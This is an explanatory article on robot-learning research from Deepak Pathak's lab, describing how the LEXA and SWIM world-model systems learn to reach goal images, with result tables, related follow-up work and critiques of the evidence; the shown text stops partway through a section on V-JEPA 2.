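# Deepak Pathak's world-model research: LEXA, SWIM and the case for general-purpose robots

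## World models and learning without task rewards

LEXA and SWIM are robot-learning systems from the laboratory of Deepak Pathak, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs the robotics company Skild AI. Both learn to predict the results of actions, and neither needs a person to write a scoring rule for each task. LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever) works in simulation, where it finds its own goals and practises reaching them. SWIM (Structured World Models for Intentionality) learns first from videos of people and then controls real robots.

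*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin et al., 2021) introduced LEXA, and *Structured World Models from Human Videos* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) introduced SWIM. Pathak is the senior author of both papers, and Russell Mendonca of Carnegie Mellon is joint first author of both, with Oleh Rybkin of the University of Pennsylvania on LEXA and Shikhar Bahl of Carnegie Mellon on SWIM. LEXA's other authors are Kostas Daniilidis and Danijar Hafner. Hafner had led the work on the kind of world model that both systems use.

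### Task rewards and goal images

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. For example, a household robot learning to open a kitchen cabinet repeatedly receives a camera image and chooses an action, such as moving its gripper two centimetres to the left. The policy, now usually a neural network, makes this choice. After each action the robot receives a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an attempt. A task reward is one that people design to measure progress on a particular job, such as opening the cabinet.

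Somebody has to write that reward. The simplest version gives one point when the cabinet is open and nothing otherwise, but an untrained robot moving its arm at random will almost never open the cabinet, so it has almost nothing to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) saw this failure in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where an agent that earned a point only for reaching the goal in the farthest room never found it in any trial.

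The usual fix is to reward partial progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the handle and then each degree the door opens. To calculate these rewards, the programmer needs the position of the handle and the angle of the door at all times, which a simulator provides but a real kitchen does not. The programmer also has to balance the rewards, since a robot that gets too much for being near the handle may learn to hover there. Even when the robot can open the cabinet reliably, none of this work carries over to opening the dishwasher.

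In the LEXA paper, Mendonca and colleagues similarly object that writing task rewards takes expertise and time and is prone to error, and that ordinary reinforcement learning needs more practice in the environment for each new task. The SWIM paper adds that a true measure of success is often hard to obtain in the real world.

Both systems take a goal image instead of a task-specific reward. To get the cabinet open, a person supplies a picture of the cabinet standing open. Opening the dishwasher requires a different picture but no new code. The system still maximises a reward, but it computes that reward itself from how far the current situation is from the picture, using the same rule for every task.

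### What the world model contains

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and the action it takes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) with popularising the idea of training a controller inside a compressed model of its environment. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues then made the idea work well from camera images with two systems, PlaNet (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018) and Dreamer (*Dream to Control*, 2019). LEXA and SWIM use the same design, which has four main components.

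| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Camera image | A list of numbers that describes the image |
| State estimator | Previous latent state, last action, encoded image | Current latent state |
| Dynamics predictor | Previous latent state, last action, no image | A prediction of the current latent state |
| Image decoder | Latent state | A reconstruction of the image |

The latent state is the compact list of numbers in which the model summarises the situation. The state estimator and the dynamics predictor both produce one, and the difference is that only the estimator has access to the new image. Training works on recorded sequences of images and actions and pushes in two directions at once. The decoded image should resemble the real one, which forces the latent state to hold on to what matters in the scene. And the state predicted without the image should match the state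 estimated with it, which is how the model learns to forecast. (Technically, training maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the recorded images.)

Each latent state has a deterministic part, h, and a random part, z:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)

Here a is the action and f is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. In the first line, the previous state and action fully determine h. In the second, the model draws z from a probability distribution that depends on h.

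In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues tested models with only the random or only the deterministic part of the state, and found that good planning needed both. Information is hard to preserve for more than a few steps in a purely random state, because fresh noise enters at each step. A purely deterministic state can represent only one future, even when a gripped cup might stay in place or slip, and a planner can easily exploit the errors in such a forecast. LEXA draws the random part, z, from a Gaussian distribution. SWIM uses the later DreamerV2, which, as *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, replaced the Gaussian variables with categorical ones, which are choices among a fixed set of options.

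Dreamer's world model also includes a predictor of the task reward. LEXA leaves this predictor out. In SWIM it is optional, and it stays untrained when the data contain no rewards.

### Practising in imagination

An imagined rollout is a sequence of states that the world model predicts, with no step taken in the real environment. For the cabinet robot, the system might start from a moment in its stored experience when the gripper was a hand's width from the handle. The encoder and state estimator turn the images up to that moment into a latent state. Without using any further images, the policy then chooses an action, such as "move forward", and the dynamics predictor produces the next latent state. From that predicted state, the policy chooses another action, perhaps "close the gripper", and the predictor produces another state. This continues for a fixed number of steps.

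The system then scores the predicted states. In Dreamer, the scores come from the reward predictor and a second network that estimates how much reward would follow after the rollout ends, so that the policy also takes later rewards into account. Since every step is computed by a neural network, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in an early action would have changed the later scores, and it adjusts the policy accordingly. It does this for thousands of rollouts in parallel, which is practical because rollouts don't use the decoder, the network that generates images during training.

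Hafner and colleagues tested how far ahead Dreamer's model could predict. They gave it the first five images of a sequence it had not trained on, and then only the actions for the next 45 steps. The images decoded from its predictions stayed close to the actual ones.

An agent with a world model can learn from fewer steps in the environment, which matters on a physical robot because each step takes time and causes wear. Across 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after 5 million steps, while D4PG, the best agent without a world model, had reached 786 after 100 million. The simulated scenes were clean, so the twentyfold saving may not hold on hardware, but *DayDreamer* (2022) later showed the same algorithm learning from scratch on four physical robots without a simulator.

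Imagined experience cannot fully replace real experience, because a policy trained only on a model's predictions also picks up the model's errors. Dreamer and LEXA therefore alternate between improving the model, training the policy inside it, and acting in the environment to collect more data. SWIM instead tries many candidate action sequences in its model and executes the best one, without training a policy in imagination. This is closer to how PlaNet worked.

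The third version of Dreamer, a later model in this family, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft after training only on recorded play and imagined rollouts. The task takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4's world model could also learn mostly from video without action labels. But Dreamer 4 still learns its task from data that include rewards, so even with a better world model, somebody has to define success.

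### From curiosity to disagreement

Without a task reward, a robot needs another way to choose its actions while it gathers data. The choice matters because the world model can only learn about what the robot has seen, and random movements in front of a closed cabinet rarely open it. Pathak had been working on this problem since his doctoral years at Berkeley.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, let the agent reward itself for being wrong. A network predicts the result of each action, and the reward is proportional to the squared error:

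curiosity reward = (η/2) · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η is a scaling constant and the features are a compressed description of the image. Familiar situations are easy to predict and earn little, so the agent moves on to unfamiliar ones. With this reward alone, and none from the game, an agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, dodging and killing enemies on the way. It got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

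An agent that earns reward for prediction errors could watch leaves moving in a breeze or static on a television forever, because neither is ever predictable in detail. The 2017 method partly addressed this problem through its choice of features. The researchers trained the feature network to predict, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken in between. Leaves don't help with that prediction, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. When the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a 3D maze, their agent still scored perfectly, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

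Pathak himself, as joint first author with Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, helped show where this answer fails. Burda and colleagues first ran curious agents in 54 simulated environments with no outside reward. Agents with the 2017 features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, though the researchers suspected that this result somewhat overstated how well curiosity works, because game designers deliberately put new things where the points are. They then put a television into the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel, which slowed learning drastically. Because the agent was now causing the noise itself, features that track the effects of its own actions could no longer reliably filter it out. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this setup as handing the agent a remote control.

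Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, kept the idea of rewarding ignorance but measured it differently. They trained five prediction models instead of one, each with different starting values and a different random sample of the data, and rewarded the agent for actions on which the five predictions diverged (ensemble disagreement).

A model trained to predict the roll of a fair die with the smallest squared error will learn to predict the average, 3.5. Its squared error will still average about 2.9 however many rolls it sees, so an agent driven by prediction error would keep rolling. An agent driven by disagreement among five models would have no reason to continue once each model had seen enough rolls, because all five would predict 3.5 and their disagreement would be close to zero. Disagreement is large where the models have seen too little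 data to converge, so noise can still attract the agent at first.

Small-scale experiments support this. In a toy problem with images of handwritten digits, a 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed high indefinitely for the 1s, but disagreement fell to nearly zero for both digits. In the maze, disagreement did about as well as prediction error when the television was absent and better when it was present.

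Pathak and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm with three objects on a table. After 700 practice interactions, the arm touched objects it had never seen before in 67% of its attempts, against 17% for random actions and 1% for curiosity based on prediction error. The prediction-error baseline also used a much less efficient learning algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 67% and 1% is due to disagreement.

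The agent can calculate disagreement for an action it has not yet taken, whereas it can calculate prediction error only after acting and seeing the outcome. This property made the more efficient algorithm possible and became important later. In 2019 the researchers used it only over short horizons, because they had no good way to predict many steps ahead from images.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), by Sekar, Rybkin, Hafner, Pathak and colleagues, introduced Plan2Explore, which combines Dreamer's world model with a reward for disagreement among predictions. Earlier curious agents learned that a place was new only by going there, and were then rewarded for returning when it was no longer new. Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy on imagined rollouts, so the policy learns to head for situations that the agent has never visited and that are predicted to be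 informative. The agent then goes there, and the new data improve the model. A variant that could look only one step beyond its past experience did worse.

The researchers tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, using only camera images. After exploring without any reward, it came close to a Dreamer agent that had received the task reward throughout, and it did better on one hopping task. In tests with a simulated cheetah, a Dreamer agent that had gathered its data while learning to run forward did no better than random exploration when it had to run backward or flip in either direction. Plan2Explore, which had gathered its data without preparing for any task, handled all four.

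To turn its exploration into a useful skill, Plan2Explore needs a reward function for the task. It uses that function to label its stored experience, trains a reward predictor on the labels, and then trains a new policy in imagination. This can happen without any further steps in the environment, but someone still has to write a reward function for each task. LEXA keeps Plan2Explore's method of exploration and adds a second policy that learns to reach any goal image it is given, before a user has specified a task.

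## LEXA: finding goals and learning to reach them in simulation

A robot that learns from goal images needs goals to practise on before a person gives it any. Some earlier agents picked rarely seen images from their stored experience as goals, and others trained an image generator on that experience and practised reaching the images it produced. Mendonca and colleagues object that both methods keep an agent from exploring far beyond what it has already seen. If the cabinet robot has never opened the door, its stored images don't include an open cabinet, and a generator trained on them is unlikely to produce one.

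LEXA uses two policies that share one world model. The explorer seeks out situations that the model can't yet predict, and the achiever practises reaching the images collected along the way. These goals come from memory, as in the earlier methods, but the explorer keeps adding images of things the agent had never seen.

### The training loop

LEXA repeats six steps:

1. Train the world model on all stored images and actions.
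2. Train the explorer on imagined rollouts, with a reward for reaching states where an ensemble of predictors disagrees.
3. Draw stored images at random as goals, and train the achiever to reach them, again on imagined rollouts.
4. If the achiever uses a learned measure of distance, update that measure on the rollouts from step 3.
5. Run the explorer for an episode in the environment and store what happens.
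6. Draw another stored image, run the achiever towards it for an episode, and store that too.

The explorer and the achiever run equal numbers of episodes in the environment. The achiever needs these episodes to expose errors in the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a kettle slides whenever the gripper brushes it, only trying this in the environment produces the data to correct the mistake.

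When training ends, a person supplies a goal image and the achiever tries to reach it without any further learning.

Many earlier goal-reaching agents reused old data by relabelling their failures. For example, if an attempt to open the cabinet ended with the gripper on the kettle, it became a successful example of touching the kettle. But the recorded actions came from an older version of the policy, which restricts the choice of learning algorithm. LEXA instead generates new rollouts in imagination with the current achiever, for any stored goal and in any quantity.

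### The explorer's reward

The explorer earns the same reward as in Plan2Explore, ensemble disagreement. LEXA calculates it as the variance of the ensemble's predictions for the next latent state, averaged over the dimensions of the state:

explorer reward = (1/N) · Σₙ Varₖ[f(s, θₖ)]ₙ

Here N is the number of dimensions, f(s, θₖ) is the prediction of network k for state s, and the variance is taken across the networks separately for each dimension n.

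Suppose the state has two dimensions and three networks predict (0.2, 0.4), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). The first number is the same in all three predictions, so its variance is 0. The second has a mean of 0.6 and squared deviations of 0.04, 0 and 0.04, so its variance is about 0.027. The reward is the average of the two variances, about 0.013. If all three networks predicted the same pair, the reward would be 0.

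### Two ways to measure closeness

The achiever needs a reward that rises as it approaches the goal image. Mendonca and colleagues tried two.

Cosine distance compares the current latent state with the latent state that the model infers from the goal image. Each is a list of numbers, which one can treat as an arrow, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cosine reward = (s · g) / (‖s‖ ‖g‖)

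Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. It needs no training, but situations that look alike tend to score as close.

Temporal distance is the number of steps it takes to get from one situation to the other. A network d learns it from pairs of states in the achiever's imagined rollouts. For two states k steps apart in a rollout of length H, the network learns to output k/H, and the achiever's reward is the negative of that output:

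temporal reward = −d(current image, goal image)

Both inputs are encoded images, and the model predicts the encoding for the current state. This removes the latent state's memory of earlier steps, which a single goal image can't contain.

The two measures can rank the same situations in opposite order. Suppose the goal image shows a block in the left bin and the robot arm parked on the right. In situation A, the arm is parked correctly but the block is in the wrong bin. In situation B, the block is in the correct bin but the arm is hovering over it. The arm fills much more of the picture than the block, so A looks more like the goal and has the smaller cosine distance. But from B the arm only has to swing back, which might take 3 steps. From A it has to reach, grasp, carry, release and return, which might take 12. Dividing by H = 15 gives temporal distances of 0.2 for B and 0.8 for A, so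 the achiever gets more reward for moving the block than for parking the arm.

A network trained only on pairs from the same rollout would not learn what to output for goals much farther away. LEXA therefore takes one in ten of its training goals from a different trajectory and labels them with the maximum distance, 1. These negative samples train the network to predict large distances for images from unrelated episodes, which are probably far away. The measure also changes as the achiever improves, because a more skilled policy takes fewer steps between the same two states.

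### What LEXA could do

Mendonca and colleagues considered the older tests of goal-reaching largely solved and built a new benchmark from four simulated domains. In RoboYoga, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot must match body poses such as lying down or balancing. In RoboBins, an arm moves two blocks between two bins, and every object must end within 10 centimetres of its target. In RoboKitchen, an arm operates a microwave, a kettle, a burner, a light switch and two cabinets, and it fails if it disturbs anything else.

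The paper's abstract gives a total of 40 goal images, but its appendix lists 12 for each of the two RoboYoga robots, 8 for RoboBins and 12 for RoboKitchen, which makes 44. Mendonca and colleagues write "over 40" on their project page.

They compared LEXA with four earlier methods:

- SkewFit practises on goals sampled so as to favour rarely seen images.
- DDL (Dynamic Distance Learning) learns a temporal distance like LEXA's, but from stored experience, and it has no separate explorer.
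- DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need) learns a range of distinguishable behaviours and then picks the one that best fits the goal image.
- GCSL (Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning) imitates whichever stored actions happened to lead to a goal.

DIAYN and GCSL also used LEXA's explorer, so their scores mainly reflect how well they learn from the data it gathers. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the goals in each domain and over three training runs with different random seeds.

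| Method | RoboKitchen | RoboBins | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, temporal distance | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, cosine distance | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| DDL | 0.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| DIAYN | 0.0 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 0.3 |
| GCSL | 0.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
| SkewFit | 0.2 | 15.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

LEXA's clearest advance was in RoboKitchen, where none of the earlier methods made any progress. With temporal distance, LEXA made progress on four of the six basic kitchen tasks, and in one successful run it moved the kettle, the light switch and a cabinet to match a single picture. In RoboBins it was the only method to make progress on every goal, including the three that involve both blocks. DDL, the best of the earlier methods there, could reach for a position and do some simple pushing.

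The researchers removed or replaced parts of LEXA one at a time to see which mattered, but only in one domain, RoboBins. Without a separate explorer, the agent did not discover the more interesting tasks. Without negative samples, it learned more slowly. Training the distance network on stored experience instead of imagined rollouts slightly lowered the agent's final success rate.

They also trained a single agent on RoboKitchen, RoboBins and Walker together. The agent made progress in all three with temporal distance, while the cosine version and DDL made no progress in RoboKitchen.

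### How strong the evidence is

LEXA does better with temporal distance when the robot has to move objects, and with cosine distance when only the robot's own body matters. A person has to choose the right measure to get the best score in each domain. Either version still beats DDL, the best earlier method, overall. A simple average over the four domains gives about 44% for temporal distance, 45% for cosine distance and 24% for DDL. On Walker, DDL scored slightly higher than temporal LEXA, but a three-point gap over three runs means little, and LEXA made progress on more of the poses.

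Mendonca and colleagues ran SkewFit's original code, which has no world model, but rebuilt the other three methods on LEXA's world model. SkewFit's low scores could therefore come from how it chooses goals, from the missing world model, or from both. DDL is a fairer comparison because it shares LEXA's world model and differs mainly in how it explores and where it learns its distances.

LEXA also did well on older tests. On SkewFit's own benchmark, it ended 2.3 centimetres from the goal when pushing an object, compared with 4.9 for SkewFit, and 1.4 centimetres away when picking one up, compared with 1.8. On seven control tasks from the Plan2Explore paper, it scored higher than Plan2Explore on four without receiving a reward function. On a set of simple robots from an earlier system called DISCERN, it beat that system's published scores on all six tasks, but the researchers had to recreate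 the goals because the originals were unavailable. The Plan2Explore and DISCERN comparisons use a single run per task with early stopping, which can overstate the performance of a run that peaks and then declines. Mendonca and colleagues warn against using these results for rigorous comparison.

LEXA reaches goals shown in new images without more training, but those images come from the same simulated scene in which it practised. Reaching goals in a new kitchen would be a different problem. The researchers did not run it on a physical robot, and named real-world tests as a next step. They also noted that goal images are an awkward way to give instructions, and suggested language as an easier one.

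### Choosing where to explore from

LEXA's explorer starts every episode from the beginning, and its achiever practises on random goals. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang et al., 2023) changed both. Its method, PEG, sends the achiever towards a goal for the first half of an episode and then hands over to the explorer. Rybkin, who had co-led the work on LEXA, also worked on PEG.

PEG chooses the goal by simulating the consequences. It proposes many candidate goals, uses the world model to imagine where the current achiever would end up if it aimed at each, and scores that final state by how much new information the explorer could expect to gather from there:

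chosen goal = the g that maximises E[Vᴱ(s_T)]

In this formula, s_T is the state the achiever ends up in when it aims at g, and Vᴱ is the explorer's estimate of its future reward. A goal can be useful even if the achiever never reaches it. In a maze, PEG sometimes gave a simulated ant a goal inside a wall, because trying to get there took the ant somewhere worth exploring.

Hu and colleagues ran each method with ten seeds. On the hardest task, stacking three blocks, PEG succeeded about 30% of the time, while LEXA and the other methods stayed near zero. Halfway through training in the ant maze, PEG had visited the farthest area about 68,000 times, compared with 3,000 for the next best method. These agents received exact positions and joint angles instead of camera images, which makes the problem easier than the one LEXA was designed to solve.

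LEXA splits its episodes equally between the explorer and the achiever. In the same experiments, it did worse than a version that gathered all its data with the explorer, so the half spent practising on random goals seemed wasted. *Dr. Strategy* (Hamed, Kim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with camera images and found the reverse. Full LEXA scored higher than the explorer-only version in all six environments, and in a large 3D maze it reached 41% against 18%. The comparison used only three seeds, but the size of the gap in the maze suggests that the achiever's practice helps in some environments.

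Hamed and colleagues handled long distances differently. Their agent, Dr. Strategy, groups everything it has seen into 64 or 128 landmarks, each a typical latent state. A third policy, the highway policy, learns only to travel to landmarks. During training, the agent favours landmarks from which exploring is likely to teach it a lot, travels to one and runs the explorer from there. When a person supplies a goal image, the agent travels to the landmark nearest the goal, and the achiever takes it the rest of the way. The achiever can therefore train on nearby goals alone.

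| Environment | LEXA (%) | Dr. Strategy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 rooms | 19.8 | 94.0 |
| 9 rooms in a spiral | 21.2 | 96.5 |
| 25 rooms | 9.6 | 67.1 |
| Small 3D maze | 51.1 | 86.7 |
| Large 3D maze | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| RoboKitchen | 24.3 | 19.4 |

Without training on nearby goals, much of the advantage disappeared. The gain was small in the large maze, where several areas share the same colours and the highway policy sometimes stopped at a wall that only looked like its landmark.

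In RoboKitchen the landmarks did not help. Hamed and colleagues suggest that the fixed camera makes kitchen scenes look too similar to form distinct landmarks, and that the tasks are too short to need them. The LEXA score in the table comes from their own version of the agent, which scored about 10 points lower in the kitchen than the original code. The original code gave them results similar to those in the LEXA paper, so LEXA's most striking result has held up in another laboratory.

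Duan, Mao and Zhu (2024), in *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation*, dropped the explorer. They argued that a model trained mostly on blocks being stacked will poorly predict what happens when they are unstacked. Their method, MUN, finds the moments when the robot's actions differ most, such as closing the gripper or letting go, and has the robot practise moving between the corresponding states in either direction. MUN stacked three blocks in more than 95% of attempts, against about 60% for the alternatives, which included a version of PEG. All the agents in this comparison also practised on goals from the task itself, which PEG's original test did not allow, so the result does not show that an agent can do without an explorer when it doesn't know what goals people will give it.

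### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ensemble disagreement; *InDRiVE* (2025), for example, applies it to world models for autonomous driving. They have also extended goal-reaching without task rewards to more complicated bodies. In *BeJEPA*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid to reach goals that specify its position, the direction it faces and its whole-body posture together, and use a learned predictor of physical consequences to refine its actions as it moves.

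The broadest test of the exploration side of LEXA came in November 2026. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared 24 exploration rewards in the same agent, based on the third version of Dreamer, and measured how useful the resulting world models were for later tasks. These tasks included moving the kettle, the light switch and the sliding cabinet in LEXA's RoboKitchen. Curiosity-based rewards, which include disagreement, did best overall, although no single reward was best in every setting.

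Simple disagreement produced an average gain of 19.8% across nine settings, compared with 18.0% and 10.7% for two more complex descendants that also measure what an ensemble doesn't know. Never Give Up did better, with 23.8%. It multiplies two kinds of novelty, how different a state is from others in the same episode and how unfamiliar it is over the agent's whole life. Its advantage was greatest in Craftax, a game in which players gather resources and combine them into tools. After 500,000 steps of practice on the game's own rewards, an agent that had first explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9.

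Keller and colleagues also found a limit to learning in imagination. In the game Craftax, training a policy for longer inside a fixed world model at first improved its immediate performance but made it worse at learning from real experience afterwards. They suspect that the policy specializes in the parts of the game that the model has already learned. LEXA is less exposed to this problem during training because it keeps updating its model with new episodes.

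Keller and colleagues' agents learned each task from a reward and never had to match a goal image, so the study did not test LEXA's achiever. The study was also done entirely in simulation, and they left for future work whether exploring there would help a real robot learn faster.

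## SWIM: a world model trained on human videos and tested on real robots

LEXA's world model learned from images and the agent's own recorded actions, but a video of a person opening a drawer contains only images. Even a record of the person's joint angles would be of little use to a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, because the two bodies are too different (the embodiment gap). SWIM therefore needed a way to describe actions that works for both human hands and robot grippers.

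### Two earlier steps in 2023

Pathak's group first had to make exploration work on a physical robot. In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) ran LEXA on a Franka arm, a common research robot, in two toy kitchens. The arm filled much of the camera image, so LEXA spent its time collecting data to improve its predictions of the arm. Their method, ALAN, masks the robot out of the image, then looks for actions that change the rest of the scene and for actions whose predicted effects differ across an ensemble of predictors.

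After 100 to 150 practice attempts per task, the researchers gave the robot goal images and ran ten trials of each task. With ALAN's data, it opened the cabinet ten times, the top shelf eight times and the fridge seven times, and picked up a knife six times. With LEXA's data, it opened the cabinet twice and failed every trial of the other three tasks. The robot reached goals by finding the most similar stored attempt and refining it, so the comparison tested LEXA's explorer but not its achiever.

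Next, in *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*, Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023) used videos of people to train a network to predict, from an image of a scene, where a hand would make contact and how it would move afterwards. Hand-detection software supplied the training labels. The researchers corrected for the movement of the camera on the person's head and transferred each label to an earlier frame, before the hand appeared. A robot's camera images contain no human hand either, so the network could make predictions for a robot without changes.

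Two robots used these predictions to collect data on eight tasks and then tried to reach goal images by imitating the best of that data. They succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 25% for Hotspots, the best of the earlier affordance methods. Hotspots predicts only where to touch, and Bahl and colleagues had the robots move in a random direction after contact when using it, which probably explains part of the gap.

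### An action that hands and grippers share

SWIM uses affordances as the actions in its world model. Each action has four parts:

aₜ = [mₜ, θₜ, uₜ, Δyₜ], where uₜ = [pₜ, dₜ]

| Part | In human videos | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mode, m | Always 0 | 0 to go to a point in the image, 1 to make a small direct movement |
| Gripper rotation, θ | Random | 0, 45 or 90 degrees at first |
| Pixel, p | Where the detector finds the hand | Where the affordance model predicts a hand would be |
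| Depth, d | Random, within 50 cm of the surface | From a depth camera for the grasp, sampled near the surface for the later point |
| Direct movement, Δy | Not used | A small shift of the gripper in any direction |

A basic manipulation takes two actions in mode 0. The first sends the gripper to the grasp pixel, and the second sends it to the pixel where the hand would be a moment later. The robot uses depth to convert each pixel into a point in space, and an ordinary controller moves the arm there. The arm doesn't have to follow the route a human arm would take. Mode 1 allows fine adjustments that the affordances can't represent.

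Ordinary video records neither depth nor gripper rotation, so Mendonca and colleagues filled in random values for both. The model can therefore learn from the human clips what happens when a hand grasps a handle and moves across the image, but it needs the robot's own attempts to learn how far to reach and how to turn the gripper.

### One drawer, three stages

SWIM first pre-trains on about 55,000 clips from Epic-Kitchens, a dataset of first-person videos of people working in kitchens. From a clip of about three seconds in which somebody pulls open a drawer, for example, it takes the first frame, the frame where the hand grasps the handle, and a later frame where the hand has moved. The hand's pixel positions in the second and third frames serve as the two actions that connect the frames, and the world model learns to predict how the scene changes. A separate affordance model learns to predict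 both positions from the first frame alone. Pre-training the world model took about 96 hours on a single graphics card.

In the second stage, a robot stands in front of a drawer in a real kitchen. The affordance model suggests where to grasp and which way to pull, and the robot tries these suggestions, adding a few small random movements at the end. It makes 25 or 50 attempts, which takes about half an hour. Some attempts might open the drawer and others might grasp nothing, but nobody labels them as successes or failures. The world model then trains on these attempts for three to four hours.

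The third stage begins when a person supplies a picture of the open drawer. SWIM looks for a plan using the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly guesses, keeps the best guesses and makes new ones that resemble them:

1. Rank the stored robot attempts by how close they came to the goal image, and draw 1,400 proposals similar to the best ones. Draw another 600 from the affordance model.
2. Use the world model to imagine the result of each proposal, and score it mainly by the cosine similarity between the predicted state and the goal.
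3. Fit a probability distribution to the highest-scoring proposals and draw new ones from it.
4. After three rounds, carry out the plan that the search has settled on.

For example, suppose SWIM only had to choose the horizontal position of the grasp in an image 128 pixels wide. The first guesses might range from 20 to 110, and those between 60 and 80, where the handle is, might score best. The second round of guesses would centre on about 70 with a smaller spread, and the third would be narrower still. The real search does this for every number in the plan at once.

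### Six tasks on two robots

Mendonca and colleagues tested SWIM on a Franka arm in a toy kitchen and on a Stretch, a mobile robot with suction cups for fingertips, in real kitchens. The Franka had to open a cabinet, pick up a toy vegetable and lift a knife from its holder. The Stretch had to open a drawer, a dishwasher and a garbage can. Each method had 25 trials per task, and a person judged whether each succeeded.

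Each single-task model learned from robot data for one task. Each joint model learned from data for all three of a robot's tasks, so the Franka had one joint model and the Stretch had another. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Cabinet | Vegetable | Knife | Drawer | Dishwasher | Can | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIM, joint | 84 | 76 | 72 | 92 | 84 | 68 | 79 |
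| SWIM, single-task | 88 | 80 | 60 | 96 | 68 | 56 | 75 |
| No video pre-training, joint | 12 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 19 |
| No video pre-training, single-task | 68 | 16 | 40 | 84 | 20 | 36 | 44 |
| Random pixels near the object, single-task | 52 | 36 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Direct movements only, single-task | 0 | 28 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Affordances without a world model | 32 | 48 | 16 | 56 | 20 | 44 | 36 |

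The researchers then retrained SWIM on the old data plus its attempts from the test, and its success rate rose above 90%. The new attempts were more useful than the earlier, untargeted ones because SWIM had been aiming at the goal.

### What human video contributed

The clearest result is that pre-training helped the joint models, which succeeded in 119 of 150 trials with it and 29 without it. A model without pre-training opened the drawer 84% of the time after learning from drawer data alone, but only 8% after learning from all three tasks. SWIM's pre-trained joint model opened it 92% of the time. Mendonca and colleagues found that without pre-training, the joint model often quickly settled on a poor way of controlling the robot.

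They also conclude that SWIM does better when tasks share data, but the evidence for this is weak. The joint models succeeded in 119 trials and the single-task models in 112, a difference that could easily be chance. The joint models did lead on the knife, the dishwasher and the can, the three tasks where the single-task models did worst, so the idea is worth testing on a larger scale.

The models without video pre-training still used the affordance model, which had learned from human videos, so human video helped in two ways. Among the single-task models, success rose from 19% with random pixels near the object to 44% with affordances, and to 75% with both affordances and video pre-training.

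Most of the world model's benefit in this experiment came from letting the robot use information from the videos. Affordances alone succeeded in 54 of 150 trials, and adding a world model trained only on robot data raised this to 66. That gap, too, could be due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether human video is better for pre-training than recordings of other robots, because the researchers didn't compare the two. They also didn't pre-train on the same human clips with the hand actions removed, which would have shown how much the shared action space affected the world model.

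The human videos used to train the world model all came from Epic-Kitchens, although the paper describes its data as "internet-scale". The 55,000 clips last about three seconds each, or about 46 hours in total. The hand detector was trained on YouTube videos, but it only supplied labels. SWIM's robots were tested on the tasks they had practised, so their success rates don't measure how well they would handle an unfamiliar drawer.

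SWIM made its plan at the start of each trial and carried it out without adjusting to new observations. If the gripper slipped off a handle, the robot would continue the pulling motion anyway. The tasks were also short and quasi-static, meaning slow enough that momentum hardly matters. Pouring a drink or catching a falling cup would need a different kind of action.

Mendonca and colleagues say that fine-tuning uses no task supervision, but in the main test SWIM used the goal images during fine-tuning as well as planning. Its world model also learned to predict how far each state was from the goal image, as measured by R3M, an existing image network trained on human videos. When the researchers removed this predictor and used the world model's own measure of similarity instead, performance stayed about the same overall. They noted that distance was hard to estimate in the vegetable task, where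 the loose objects moved a lot during training.

### Larger systems in 2025 and 2026

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) also learned from video first, added a small amount of robot data and planned towards goal images. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the features of the hidden parts. Unlike SWIM, it learned nothing about actions at this stage. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict the effects of actions, using less than 62 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling Franka robot arms.

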